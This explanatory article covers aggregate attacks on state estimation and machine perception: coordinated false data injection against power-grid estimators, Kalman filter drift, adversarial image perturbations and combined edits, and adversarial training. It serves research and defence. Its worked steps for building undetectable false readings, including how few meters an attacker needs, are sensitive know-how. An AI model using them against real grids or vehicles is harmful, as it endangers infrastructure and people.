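# How individually harmless perturbations combine to mislead machine perception and state estimation

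## What does it mean for harmless-looking changes to add up to an attack?

A system's *state* is made up of quantities that nobody can read directly, such as the voltage angles in a power grid or the exact position of a moving car. State estimation computes these quantities from measurements that are each slightly wrong. Grid control rooms, aircraft, robots and self-driving cars all rely on it, and nearly all of them combine many inputs because the combination is usually more accurate than any single input. An attacker can exploit this combining to falsify the result. An *aggregate attack* is a set of deliberate changes to the inputs, called *perturbations*, each of which looks acceptable or does little by itself, but which together move the estimate further than the system's users can tolerate.

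### Three thermometers in one room

Suppose a room is at 20.0 °C and three thermometers in it read 20.3, 19.8 and 19.9. The temperature is the state, the readings are the measurements, and the difference between a reading and the true temperature is noise. One thermometer would be enough to estimate the temperature, so the other two are redundancy. They make the average more accurate and let the owner check a suspicious reading against the others.

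Averaging the three is sensor fusion in its simplest form. Larger systems combine different kinds of sensors because they tend to fail in different conditions. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) describes how this happens in self-driving cars. Atmospheric delays and reflected signals degrade GPS, while rain, fog or an outdated map degrade LiDAR positioning, in which the car matches its laser scans against stored ones.

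The usual model for all this is linear:

z = Hx + e

Here z lists the m measurements, x the n state quantities and e the errors, and the matrix H describes how each measurement depends on the state. For the thermometers, n is 1 and H is a column of three ones. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) analyses power grids, where x holds voltage angles, z holds meter readings, and H follows from the grid's layout and the impedances of its lines. The linear form is an approximation for power grids, since the full power-flow equations are nonlinear.

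Least-squares estimation picks the state x̂ that minimizes the weighted sum of squared differences between actual and predicted measurements. Each squared difference is weighted by the inverse of its meter's error variance, so precise meters count more. If W is the diagonal matrix of these weights, the solution is x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz. For three equally precise thermometers, this is the average, 20.0.

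What remains, z − Hx̂, is the *residual*, which is 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 in the example. It measures only how far the readings disagree with the estimate computed from them and so, indirectly, with each other. The error is a different quantity, the distance from the estimate to the true temperature, which the owner does not know.

An operator decides whether disagreement is suspicious by comparing the size of the residual with a *threshold*. In the chi-squared test, the operator divides each residual by the standard deviation of the noise (say 0.5 °C), squares the results and adds them up. For the thermometers, the sum is 0.56. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, here two. It then exceeds 5.99 one time in twenty when nothing is wrong, so a threshold of 5.99 produces false alarms at that rate. A higher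 threshold produces fewer false alarms but lets an attacker cause larger residuals without being detected.

### When the state changes

A moving car needs a new estimate many times a second, and the previous one is too useful to throw away. The Kalman filter keeps it. In the scalar case, with one quantity to track, the filter carries the last estimate forward with a model of how the state changes and gets a prediction x̂⁻ with variance P⁻. A new measurement z with noise variance R then corrects the prediction:

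x̂ = x̂⁻ + K(z − x̂⁻), where K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R)

The *gain* K, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the residual is added to the prediction to get the new estimate. For example, if a thermometer reports every minute, the prediction is 20.0, P⁻ = 0.09 and R = 0.16, then the gain is 0.36. A reading of 20.8 leaves a residual of 0.8 and raises the estimate to about 20.29.

The chi-squared test also applies here. The expected variance of the residual is P⁻ + R, so the test statistic is (z − x̂⁻)² / (P⁻ + R), or 2.56 for the reading of 20.8. Shen and colleagues give 3.841 as the usual threshold, which for a single measurement again means one false alarm in twenty, so the reading passes. A reading of 21.0 would score 4.0, and the filter would discard it or use only part of it. Because P⁻ appears in both formulas, when the prediction is more uncertain the filter corrects it by a larger share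 of the residual and also accepts larger residuals.

### A definition, and two meanings of "benign"

Let x̂₀ be the estimate from unaltered inputs and x̂(d₁, …, dₖ) the estimate after k perturbations, with k at least two. Let ε be the tolerance, the largest shift that the users of the estimate can accept. The perturbations form an aggregate attack if each dᵢ is acceptable alone and

‖x̂(d₁, …, dₖ) − x̂₀‖ > ε.

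Whether a set of perturbations counts as this kind of attack depends on what "acceptable alone" means. It can mean that each perturbation *passes its check*, so the test on that input raises no alarm, or that each *has little effect alone*, changing the estimate by at most ε (‖x̂(dᵢ) − x̂₀‖ ≤ ε).

Often both hold. Suppose the tolerance is 0.5 °C and the owner's check accepts any reading between 15 and 25 °C. Adding 0.9 °C to one thermometer passes the check and moves the average by 0.3 °C. Adding 0.9 °C to all three moves the average by 0.9 °C, but the residuals do not change because the differences between the readings stay the same. This is the simplest case of a general condition, a = Hc, that Liu and colleagues proved for power grids. Altering any two thermometers is enough here, since it moves the average by 0.6 °C and keeps the chi-squared statistic under 5.99.

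But either property can hold without the other. With a single thermometer in the room, the least-squares estimate equals the reading and the residual is always zero, so a falsified reading of 24 °C passes both the range check and the residual test and makes the estimate wrong by 4 °C. Conversely, if a fourth, very poor thermometer with a noise standard deviation of 5 °C joins the original three and reads 50 °C, that reading fails any sensible check. Yet even if the estimator used it, the estimate would move by only about 0.1 °C because the reading has so little weight.

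The distinction matters when reading the literature because papers often use one word for both. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, rates the intensity of an error as low if it is unobservable or looks like an ordinary fault, medium if it is noticeable but has limited impact, and high if it clearly exceeds ordinary faults. The low grade depends only on detection, while the medium grade also depends on effect, so an undetectable error with a large effect would count as low.

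An attack can pass every individual check without being *stealthy*. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack stealthy if the detector's output, computed from the residual, never exceeds the threshold. Noise alone sets off some alarms, so a more practical, looser definition is that the attack keeps a named detector's alarm rate at or near its normal level. An aggregate attack may not meet even the looser definition. For example, if an attacker adds 1.4 °C to each of the first two thermometers, each change alone stays in range and within tolerance. Together the changes move the average by 0.93 °C, but they also raise the chi-squared statistic to 6.9, which sets off the alarm.

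In a linear estimator, the joint shift is the sum of the separate shifts, so k perturbations that each move the estimate by at most ε can together move it by at most kε. Systems that vote or discard outliers have no such bound. If the owner takes the middle reading of the three thermometers instead of the average, the result stays between the two genuine readings when one thermometer is false, but two false thermometers that agree can set it to any value.

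### Strong perturbations and unlucky faults

Fusion gives reasonable protection against a single strong perturbation. If a GPS position jumps across the street, it fails the chi-squared test and the filter discards it. Zhang and colleagues stress that a sensor error matters only if it survives fusion and the later stages of the system. If a strong perturbation does get through, the defender may be able to fix the problem by tightening the check that missed it. But in an aggregate attack whose members each have little effect, there may be no single input wrong enough to catch.

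Accidents are harder to tell apart from attacks, because the same pattern sometimes occurs naturally. On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan during a check flight, killing all seven people on board. The Flight Safety Foundation, summarising the French investigators' report, traces part of the cause to a rinse of the aircraft three days earlier. Water entered at least two of the three sensors that measure the angle of attack (the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air), froze at altitude, and locked their vanes at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, both plausible values for cruising flight. The aircraft's computers rejected whichever sensor deviated from the other two, so they rejected the working one. If only one vane had frozen, they would have rejected that sensor instead. When the crew slowed down at low altitude to test the automatic stall protection,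 it never activated. The investigators also faulted the crew's preparation.

The US Department of Transportation's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* describes a similar failure on an A321 in service, where two of these probes jammed during a climb, again because water froze.

Power engineers call the general problem *interacting* bad measurements, meaning correlated errors that can give a good measurement the largest scaled residual. A procedure that removes the measurement with the largest scaled residual then removes the wrong one. Liu and colleagues review engineers' methods for handling such cases and point out that all of them still rely on a large residual to detect that anything is wrong.

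So errors can add up in the same way in an accident and in an attack, but the combination comes about differently. Engineers can estimate how often a common cause will affect two sensors, and can reduce the chance (the A320 maintenance manual requires tape over the sensor gaps before a wash). An attacker selects the combination that works, however unlikely it would be as an accident, and can adjust it when the system changes.

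### Three ways to spread an attack, and what each requires

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) describes an attacker by three resources: knowledge of the system's model, *disclosure* (access to live data) and *disruption* (the power to alter or block data). How much of each resource an attacker needs depends heavily on how the perturbations are spread.

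**Across sensors.** The attacker alters several measurements at once, as with the thermometers. The attacker needs control of several channels and usually knowledge of H, since the changes have to fit together. H is trivial for the thermometers, but learning it is a serious obstacle for a power grid. Liu and colleagues note that the grid's configuration changes often with maintenance and outages, and that normally only the control centres hold it. They also note that many of the meters are physically protected.

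**Over time**, one channel may be enough if the attacker can control it for a while. If the attacker adds 0.8 °C to three successive readings in the earlier Kalman filter example, the estimate, ignoring noise, ends up 0.29, then 0.47, then 0.59 °C too high. The third error exceeds the tolerance of 0.5 °C, though every reading passes the test. A single false reading would have caused an error of 0.29 °C, which later genuine readings would gradually remove.

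A reading that passes the filter's test alone may pass only because of the false readings before it. Once the estimate is at 20.59, the filter accepts a reading of 21.5, which it would have rejected at the start, because the test is centred on a prediction that earlier false readings have already shifted. An attacker who wants to use this needs some idea of the current estimate. In their study of GPS spoofing (counterfeit satellite signals), Shen and colleagues assume that the attacker follows the target car and tracks its position. Cruder methods need less information. According to Teixeira and colleagues, adding a constant bias takes only limited knowledge of the model and no information about the current state, and an attacker who records genuine data and replays it needs no model, only the ability to read and overwrite the channel.

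An attack can be spread **among contributors** when a system accepts inputs from parties it does not control, such as other vehicles that share what their sensors detect. An attacker can act as one or more of these contributors without breaking into anyone else's equipment. Coordinating several attackers is difficult, but *decentralized* attacks can work without communication. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) models attackers at separate locations who draw their perturbations at random and independently of each other. They aim to reduce the information that the measurements carry about the state while avoiding detection, rather than to plant a chosen false value. Independent errors are less effective at shifting an estimate because they partly cancel. If a system averages N thermometers and each adds an independent, zero-mean error of typical size s, the average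 moves by about s/√N, whereas it moves by s if they all push the same way. Attackers who want to steer an estimate therefore benefit from at least agreeing on a direction beforehand.

These routes can be combined, and the same sensor network may be vulnerable to all of them. Much of the theory does not address what a real attacker could find out. Anand and colleagues observe that a large part of the literature assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the plant, the controller, the detector and its threshold, which they defend as a worst-case benchmark. They estimate how likely an attack is by the number of components the attacker has to compromise, and treat attacks that need fewer as more likely. An attacker can know far more of a system than they control. In *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026), the attacker is omniscient and runs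 a private copy of the estimation process to plan each deception, but some sensors remain secure, and the defender uses those to build a model of the system.

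## Why does checking each input on its own miss the combined effect?

Checking each input on its own, known as *per-input validation*, has to tolerate small errors because sensors are noisy. An attacker who shifts one sensor's reading within that tolerance gains little. If the attacker shifts the readings of ten sensors, the shifts add up while the noise partly cancels.

### Ten sensors, each off by one standard deviation

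Suppose ten sensors measure the same quantity, each with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. The operator compares each reading with a trusted prediction from another source and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 3σ. Each reading from a working sensor has a 0.27% chance of triggering a false alarm. Suppose an attacker then adds σ to every reading.

Noise then only has to add another 2σ in the same direction to trip an alarm, so each sensor trips with probability about 2.3%. At least one of the ten trips in about 21% of rounds (1 − 0.977¹⁰), so the operator gets ten acceptable readings in roughly four rounds out of five.

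The average of the ten readings has also moved by σ, but its standard error is only σ/√10, or 0.316σ, so the shift is 3.16 standard errors. A single test that raises an alarm when the average differs from the prediction by more than three standard errors will detect this shift about 56% of the time.

The operator could try to catch up by tightening the individual thresholds, but each of the ten tests adds its own false alarms:

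| Test | False alarm in a round without an attack | Alarm in a round with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Each sensor at 3σ | 2.7% | 21% |
| Each sensor at 2.41σ | 15% | 56% |
| Each sensor at 3.64σ | 0.27% | 4% |
| Average of all ten at 3 standard errors | 0.27% | 56% |

To match the pooled test's 56% detection rate, the individual tests need thresholds of 2.41σ. At ten rounds of readings a second, those thresholds produce about three false alarms every two seconds, compared with one every 37 seconds for the pooled test. If the operator sets the thresholds to match the pooled test's false alarm rate instead, the individual tests catch the attack only 4% of the time.

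The individual tests do so badly because they reduce each reading to a yes or no before anyone combines them. A reading 1.8σ too high counts the same as a perfect one. Ten readings that are all off in the same direction are strong evidence that something is wrong, but the ten yes-or-no results don't contain that evidence.

More sensors make the problem worse. If the attacker shifts each of N sensors by δ, the average moves by √N·δ/σ standard errors. With 100 sensors, a shift of 0.3σ moves the average by three standard errors but raises each sensor's alarm rate only from 0.27% to 0.40%. The same arithmetic applies to successive readings from one sensor, which is why there are tests that combine current and past readings.

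The pooled test does well here partly because it averages the deviations, and the attacker shifted every reading in the same direction. The chi-squared test, which ignores the signs of the deviations, catches this attack only about 18% of the time at the same false alarm rate. The pooled test's performance also depends on the noise being independent across sensors. If the noise in every pair of sensors has a correlation of 0.2, the average is noisier, the attack moves it by only 1.9 standard errors, and a pooled test with its threshold adjusted for this catches the attack about 13% of the time. The prediction must also come from a source the attacker cannot influence. If the operator computes the expected value from the same ten readings, the common shift cancels out of the residuals, as it did with the three thermometers.

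### Ten thousand pixels

An image is a much larger set of inputs, and no one has a trusted prediction for each pixel. In the early 2010s researchers found that image classifiers mislabel *adversarial examples*, pictures with changes too small for a person to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a linear model is enough to produce them. A common guess until then was that the extreme non-linearity of neural networks caused them.

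A linear classifier multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products, and picks a label according to which side of a boundary the total falls on. If an attacker can change each input by at most ε, the score can move by at most

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where n is the number of inputs and m the average absolute weight. The attacker reaches this maximum by raising every input with a positive weight by ε and lowering every input with a negative weight by ε.

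Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, the average absolute weight is 0.01, and ε = 1/255, which is one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. Changing one pixel by one step moves the score by about 0.00004 on average. Changing every pixel by one step, each in the direction that pushes the score toward the boundary, moves it by 0.39. If the image was 0.3 from the boundary, the label flips, although no pixel has changed by more than the smallest amount the file format can record.

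Coordination does most of the work. If each pixel moves one step up or down at random, the score typically moves by only 0.004 (with equal weights), a hundredth as much. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same thing in training. One of their networks mislabelled 89.4% of attacked handwritten digits. They trained a larger version on attacked images, and the error fell to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same size per pixel instead, the error was still 86.2%. (The permitted change in these tests was a quarter of the brightness range, far more than one step, but people can still read the digits easily.)

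Not every large linear model is fragile, because the product εmn grows with n only if the average weight m does not shrink as inputs are added. In a plain average, each of n sensors has weight 1/n, so a shift of ε in all of them moves the result by ε whether there are ten sensors or a thousand. Fragility also depends on the distance to the boundary. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that, for a classifier whose boundary is at zero, a small perturbation can change the label if the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) cites experiments in which linear classifiers were not vulnerable to adversarial examples, and lists this as a limitation of the linear explanation.

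Many neural networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they behave linearly within small regions and change slope between them. The linear explanation assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed the regions exactly and found that the two images usually lie in different ones. The path from the image to its adversarial version even crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. This refutes the assumption as stated, but adding up the pixel effects may still be a fair approximation if the slope changes little between regions, which the finding leaves open.

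*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) suggests that the explanation depends on the size of the perturbation. When perturbations are small, a substantial share of adversarial examples are "bugs", quirks of one network that rarely mislead another. Past a certain size, attacks mostly use *non-robust features*, faint patterns that help predict the label but that small changes can overwrite. The pixel changes in these attacks carry information together, even though no single pixel does.

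Newer models still have the weakness found in the networks of 2014. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes how small image perturbations mislead several open-source models that answer questions about pictures. In one example, the model mistakes a military tank for an ambulance.

The linear argument holds exactly for linear estimators, such as the least-squares estimator in the previous section, but only roughly for neural networks.

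### Two changes that cross a boundary together

Two changes can alter a system's decision together when neither does alone, even if their effects on the underlying score add up exactly. Suppose a camera system reports a stop sign whenever a score is above zero, and an unaltered sign scores 1.0. Dimming the picture lowers the score by 0.6, and so does tilting it. After either change alone, the score is 0.4 and the system still reports the sign. After both, the score is −0.2 and the system no longer reports it. A tester who tries the changes one at a time and records only the label would conclude that both are harmless.

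The changes can also interact, so that their joint effect on the score differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose each change now lowers the score by only 0.4, but the two together lower it by an extra 0.5 because the tilted shape is harder to make out in a dim picture. Either change alone leaves a score of 0.6, and both together leave −0.3. Adding the separate effects would give 0.2 and a correct label, so even a tester who records the scores would miss the problem unless they tried both changes together.

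Interactions can also go the other way, with two changes doing less harm together than the sum of their separate harms. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) examined which of several simultaneous image faults caused failures in robot controllers that turn camera images and a spoken or written task into movements. With one controller, OpenVLA, altered lighting and an altered camera view could each cause failure alone. When both were present, correcting only the lighting cut the estimated risk of failure by 0.04, and correcting only the view cut it by 0.19. Correcting both cut it by 0.86, close to the measured reduction of 0.85. An engineer who fixed one fault at a time might well have concluded that the lighting was harmless and underestimated the effect of the camera view. For another controller, π0.5, the effects were mostly additive, so the interaction depends on the model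 as well as on the faults.

### Recolouring, relighting and rotating a picture

The most detailed measurements of deliberate combinations come from tests on image classifiers. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) attacked classifiers with five edits that leave a picture recognisable: changes of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, and a small rotation. Pixel noise was an optional sixth. For each edit, they searched a fixed range for the value that misled the classifier most. They report *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack.

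On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinarily trained ResNet50 (a standard classifier design of the mid-2010s) classified 95.2% of images correctly without an attack. Accuracy fell to 94.0% when saturation alone was changed, 93.7% for contrast, 92.1% for brightness, 88.1% for rotation and 81.8% for hue. With all five changes combined, it fell to 44.2%.

Some of that drop would have happened without any interaction, because different edits mislead the classifier on different images. The success rates show how much. Taken alone, the five edits flipped 1.4%, 1.6%, 3.3%, 8.0% and 14.4% of the images that the network had labelled correctly. Even if no image was vulnerable to two different edits, that makes 28.7% at most. The combination flipped 53.6%, so at least a quarter of the images resisted every single edit and gave way to all five, provided that the searches with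 one edit did not miss many successes. The same comparison for other networks and datasets gives a mixed picture:

| Dataset and training | Sum of the five single success rates | Success rate of all five together |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 28.7% | 53.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against pixel noise | 51.3% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against combinations | 15.3% | 19.8% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers), ordinary training | 14.5% | 28.0% |
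| ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), ordinary training | 66.8% | 72.9% |

On ImageNet, combining the edits lowered accuracy by barely more than the sum of their separate effects. Much of the loss came from hue, which alone cut accuracy from 76.1% to 50.9%. Hsiung and colleagues let the hue take any value on the colour wheel, so it can hardly count as a change with little effect. Adding the smaller edits of saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast in turn still lowered accuracy further, to 45.8%, 33.4%, 25.8% and 21.1%.

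Pixel noise alone reduced the accuracy of the ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to 0%, so adding other edits could not lower it further. The combined effect is easier to see in a CIFAR-10 network trained against pixel noise, which kept 53.5% accuracy under pixel noise alone, 21.3% under the five edits, and 3.7% under the five edits and pixel noise together.

The order of the edits matters too, because each one acts on the output of the one before. For a pixel with brightness 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, adding 0.2 and then multiplying by 1.3 gives 0.91, while multiplying first gives 0.85. Clipping at the ends of the scale can also discard detail that a later edit cannot restore. When the researchers searched for the most harmful order instead of shuffling all five edits, the ordinarily trained network's accuracy fell from 59.7% to 44.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.2% to 20.6%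 on ImageNet.

For networks trained against pixel noise, the noise was more effective when added after another edit than before it. On ImageNet, a contrast change followed by noise succeeded against one such network on 58.2% of images, compared with 48.8% in the reverse order. This is probably because noise chosen last can be fitted to the already edited image, whereas a later edit disturbs the noise.

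These results also depend on how well the attacker searches. When Hsiung and colleagues adjusted all five edits at once instead of one after another, the success rate against the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network dropped from 53.6% to 30.9%. They think the larger number of variables made the search harder. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that a better search could lower. This matters more for combinations than for single edits because there is more to search.

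Most of this work counts wrong labels, but a robot or a spacecraft needs a position. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) applies the idea to pose estimation, which computes an object's position and orientation. It widens the permitted rotation and contrast changes together and records the error in the estimated position. That error is closer than a count of wrong labels to the tolerance that defines an aggregate attack.

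### Training on combinations

The usual defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the correct answers. But training against one kind of change can leave the network vulnerable to others, or even make it more vulnerable to them. On CIFAR-10, the network trained against pixel noise scored 21.3% under the five combined edits, compared with 44.2% for the ordinarily trained one.

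Hsiung and colleagues took a network already trained against pixel noise and trained it further on combinations of all six changes. Accuracy rose to about 66% under the five edits and from 3.7% to between 19% and 22% under all six changes, depending on how they ordered the changes in training. The network therefore still mislabeled about four in five images when an attacker used all six. Accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 82% compared with 95% for ordinary training, and accuracy under pixel noise alone fell from 53.5% to between 43% and 47%.

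Searching for harmful edit values during training seems to protect a model better than choosing them at random. On a larger network, Hsiung and colleagues added random edits to the training images before ordinary adversarial training. The best version of this method reached 47.5% accuracy under the five edits, while training on combinations found by search reached about 67%.

The standard pixel-noise test only weakly predicted resistance to combinations for the ten top models on a public leaderboard, with rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.38. But the rankings from the two versions of the combination test, one with random order and one with searched order, had a correlation of just 0.16 with each other. Ten models are probably too few to settle whether the pixel-noise test is a good predictor.

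Developers may not need to collect examples of every combination. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trains one model to reproduce changes in brightness and another to reproduce changes in contrast, then chains them to generate training images with both. On images of house numbers, classifiers trained this way were nearly 25% more robust to the combined changes than the baselines. This experiment used natural lighting changes, though, not ones chosen by an attacker.

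Defences against different kinds of perturbation still conflict. *TaFD* (2026) attributes this to the network having to stop reacting to fine local detail to resist pixel noise, but ignore broad changes across the whole picture to resist edits such as hue shifts or rotations. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) trains a network against pixel noise and 18 kinds of edit. Giving pixel noise more weight in training improved resistance to it and reduced the emphasis on the edits, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. The paper mentions combined perturbations only as future research.

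*StyleAT* (2026), on face recognition, trains on a combination of perturbations because some attacks that appear to alter only a visible feature of the face may also add imperceptible pixel noise. The training edits each face first, then adds such noise to the edited picture. This did not reduce resistance to attacks that seem to use no noise.

A developer can also try to detect altered images and reject them. In *AEGIS*, Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026) describe a detector that sorts images into six categories, one for clean images and five for different attacks, with 90.7% accuracy. They acknowledge that hybrid attacks, which mix several methods, often fall outside what a detector has seen in training. Such a detector can be trained on each method separately and still have no category for the combination.

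### Is a combination worse than one change of the same total size?

Hsiung and colleagues' experiments show that a classifier can withstand each edit separately and still fail when all of them are applied together. Each edit kept its full range when combined with others, so five edits could change a picture far more than one. The experiments therefore cannot show whether an attacker limited to a fixed total amount of change should spread it across several edits.

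In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) compared two attackers on networks trained against two types of perturbation, pixel noise and rotation with shift. The first attacker splits a fixed budget between the types, so one who uses 30% of the permitted pixel noise may use only 70% of the permitted rotation and shift. The second uses the whole budget on whichever type works better for each image.

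| Dataset | Types of change | Accuracy, better single type | Accuracy, split budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Pixel noise; rotation and shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel noise; rotation and shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two forms of pixel noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Splitting helped a good deal when the perturbation types were very different, but little when both were pixel noise, one limited by the largest change to any pixel and the other by the total change.

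Tramèr and Boneh explain the difference with a linear classifier. Suppose the full budget of one kind of noise can move the score by at most D₁, and the full budget of the other by at most D₂. A fraction β of the first combined with 1 − β of the second can then move it by at most βD₁ + (1 − β)D₂. This is never more than the larger of D₁ and D₂, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting the budget between the two.

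In Tramèr and Boneh's model, a small rotation or shift may do much of the damage of a large one, because it may already move an informative pixel away from the position the classifier relies on. Suppose that half the permitted movement does 70% of the full damage, half the permitted noise does 50%, and full movement and full noise are equally harmful. Half of each then does 50% + 70%, or 120%, of the damage that either does alone at full strength. Tramèr and Boneh prove that in their model the mixture is strictly stronger even against a linear classifier. Splitting a budget between two changes therefore does more damage when one of them has diminishing returns, and it can also do more when the changes reinforce each other.

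Natural faults seem to combine less harmfully. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) corrupted the inputs of AI models that take several kinds of data, such as images and text, and found that corrupting several together was mostly no worse than the most harmful single corruption. In a closer study of four types of combination, the joint loss for each type was on average 0.9 to 22.6 percentage points smaller than the sum of the separate losses. The strongest single corruption accounted for most of the damage. An attacker, though, would look for the few combinations that are worse than any single corruption.

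"Equal total size" also needs a definition. Degrees of rotation and brightness steps have no natural common scale, and Tramèr and Boneh's fractions of each budget are a convention. Even for the ten sensors, where every change is in the same unit, the advantage of spreading the attack depends on how size is measured. If size is the sum of the shifts, ten shifts of σ equal one shift of 10σ. Both move the average by σ, but the single large shift is almost certain to trip its sensor's 3σ alarm, so spreading the attack only makes it harder to detect. If size is the square root of the sum of squares, ten shifts of σ equal one shift of 3.16σ, which moves the average by only 0.32σ and trips its sensor's alarm 56% of the time. By this measure, spreading the attack moves the average about three times as far and also makes the attack harder to detect.

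## When do altered readings shift an estimate and still agree with one another?

The residual test compares the readings with one another, so it catches many attacks that per-input validation misses. As with the three thermometers, though, it cannot detect false readings that still agree with one another. Liu and colleagues showed this for power grids in 2009 and extended the analysis in 2011. Power engineers had long known that some errors do not change the residual, as Sandberg, Teixeira and Johansson point out in *On Security Indices for State Estimators in Power Networks* (2010). Liu and colleagues took the attacker's perspective and asked how many meters such an attack needs and how large an error it can cause.

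### Why the residual stays the same

Let a be the list of the attacker's changes, with one entry per meter and a zero for every meter left alone. The operator then receives z + a instead of z. If Q stands for the least-squares matrix (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW, the honest estimate is x̂ = Qz, and the estimate from the altered readings is

Q(z + a) = x̂ + Qa.

Now suppose that a = Hc for some list c of n numbers. Multiplying out gives QH = (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH), which is the identity matrix, so Qa = QHc = c. The estimate therefore moves by exactly c. The new residual is

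(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the old one, because Hc cancels. Every entry of the residual is unchanged, so any test that uses only the residual gives the same result as before, whatever its threshold. And since c can be any list of numbers, the error can be as large as the attacker likes.

Only changes of the form Hc leave the residual the same. A change a adds a − HQa to the residual, so if the residual stays the same, a = H(Qa), which is Hc with c = Qa.

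Hc is the amount by which the readings would change if the state moved by c. With z = Hx + e, the altered readings are H(x + c) + e, which is what unaltered meters with the same noise would show if the true state were x + c. The residual test checks only whether some possible state explains the readings, and x + c does.

### Three meters on a junction

Suppose two power flows, x₁ and x₂, join into a single line. Three equally precise meters measure x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂. The operator can detect a false reading only by checking whether the first two readings add up to the third. When the readings don't add up, least squares spreads the mismatch equally over the three meters.

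Without noise, raising the first reading by 1 creates a mismatch of 1 and residuals of ⅓, ⅓ and −⅓. Their combined length, the square root of the sum of their squares, is 0.58. Raising the third reading by 1 gives residuals of −⅓, −⅓ and ⅓, which have the same combined length. If the attacker raises both readings by 1, the residuals cancel.

| Change | Length of residual | Shift in x₁ | Shift in x₂ |
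|---|---|---|---|
| First reading +1 | 0.58 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| Third reading +1 | 0.58 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| First and third readings +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Here the residual test can detect each change alone but not the two together. The opposite was true of the ten sensors, where each shift was hard to detect alone and the combination was much easier to detect with a pooled test.

Whether the pair is an aggregate attack depends on how noisy the meters are. If each meter's noise has a standard deviation of σ, the mismatch has a standard deviation of 1.73σ, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate allows mismatches of up to 3.39σ. With σ = 0.1, the limit is 0.34, so either change alone would almost certainly raise an alarm. With σ = 0.5, the limit is 1.70, and a single change of 1 passes about 79% of the time. If the operator can also tolerate errors of up to 0.8 in either flow, each change alone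 would probably pass the test and cause an acceptable error, but the two together push x₁ beyond the tolerance.

When the meters are precise, the attacker has to get both changes into the same round of readings, because a round with only one of them would reveal the attack.

### How many meters it takes

An attacker rarely controls every meter. Liu and colleagues proved that with m meters and n state variables, an attacker who controls any k meters can always find a nonzero a = Hc if k is greater than m − n. Because the m readings have to fit n state variables, the changes must satisfy m − n independent conditions. The attacker chooses k numbers, and such conditions always have a nonzero solution when there are more unknowns than conditions. For the junction, m − n is 1, so any two meters are enough. For example, the attacker can raise the first reading and lower the second by the same amount,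 which leaves the sum correct.

The theorem guarantees an attack even if the attacker has the worst possible selection of meters, so the number it gives is high. It also guarantees only some error, not necessarily in a state variable the attacker cares about. To see what a better selection achieves, Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five standard IEEE test grids with between 9 and 300 *buses*, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. The simulated meters recorded the power entering or leaving each bus and the flow on every line. The largest grid had 1,122 meters and about 300 state variables.

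| Attacker's aim in the 300-bus grid | Meters needed |
|---|---|
| Some undetected error, with any selection of meters | 823 (guaranteed by the theorem) |
| Some undetected error, with well-chosen meters | 4 |
| A chosen error in one variable, no change in the others | usually about 10, always under 40 |
| A chosen error in one variable, any change in the others | at most 27 |
| Chosen errors in ten variables, no change in the others | 55 to 140 |

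Four meters were enough in all five grids because each bus is connected to only a few others, which makes most entries of H zero. A bus at the end of a single line affects just four readings: the power at that bus, the power at its neighbour, and the flow at each end of the line. Larger grids have more such buses, so size gives no protection here.

Attackers who have to take whatever meters they can reach do much worse. With a random 30% of the meters, an attack existed in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus grid and 10% on the 118-bus grid. Success was nearly certain with 40% of the meters on the 300-bus grid and 60% on the 118-bus grid. Planting a chosen error in a chosen variable was harder. Even when other variables were free to change, the attacker needed about 70% of the meters to succeed in more than 60% of trials.

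### Using the tolerated error as well

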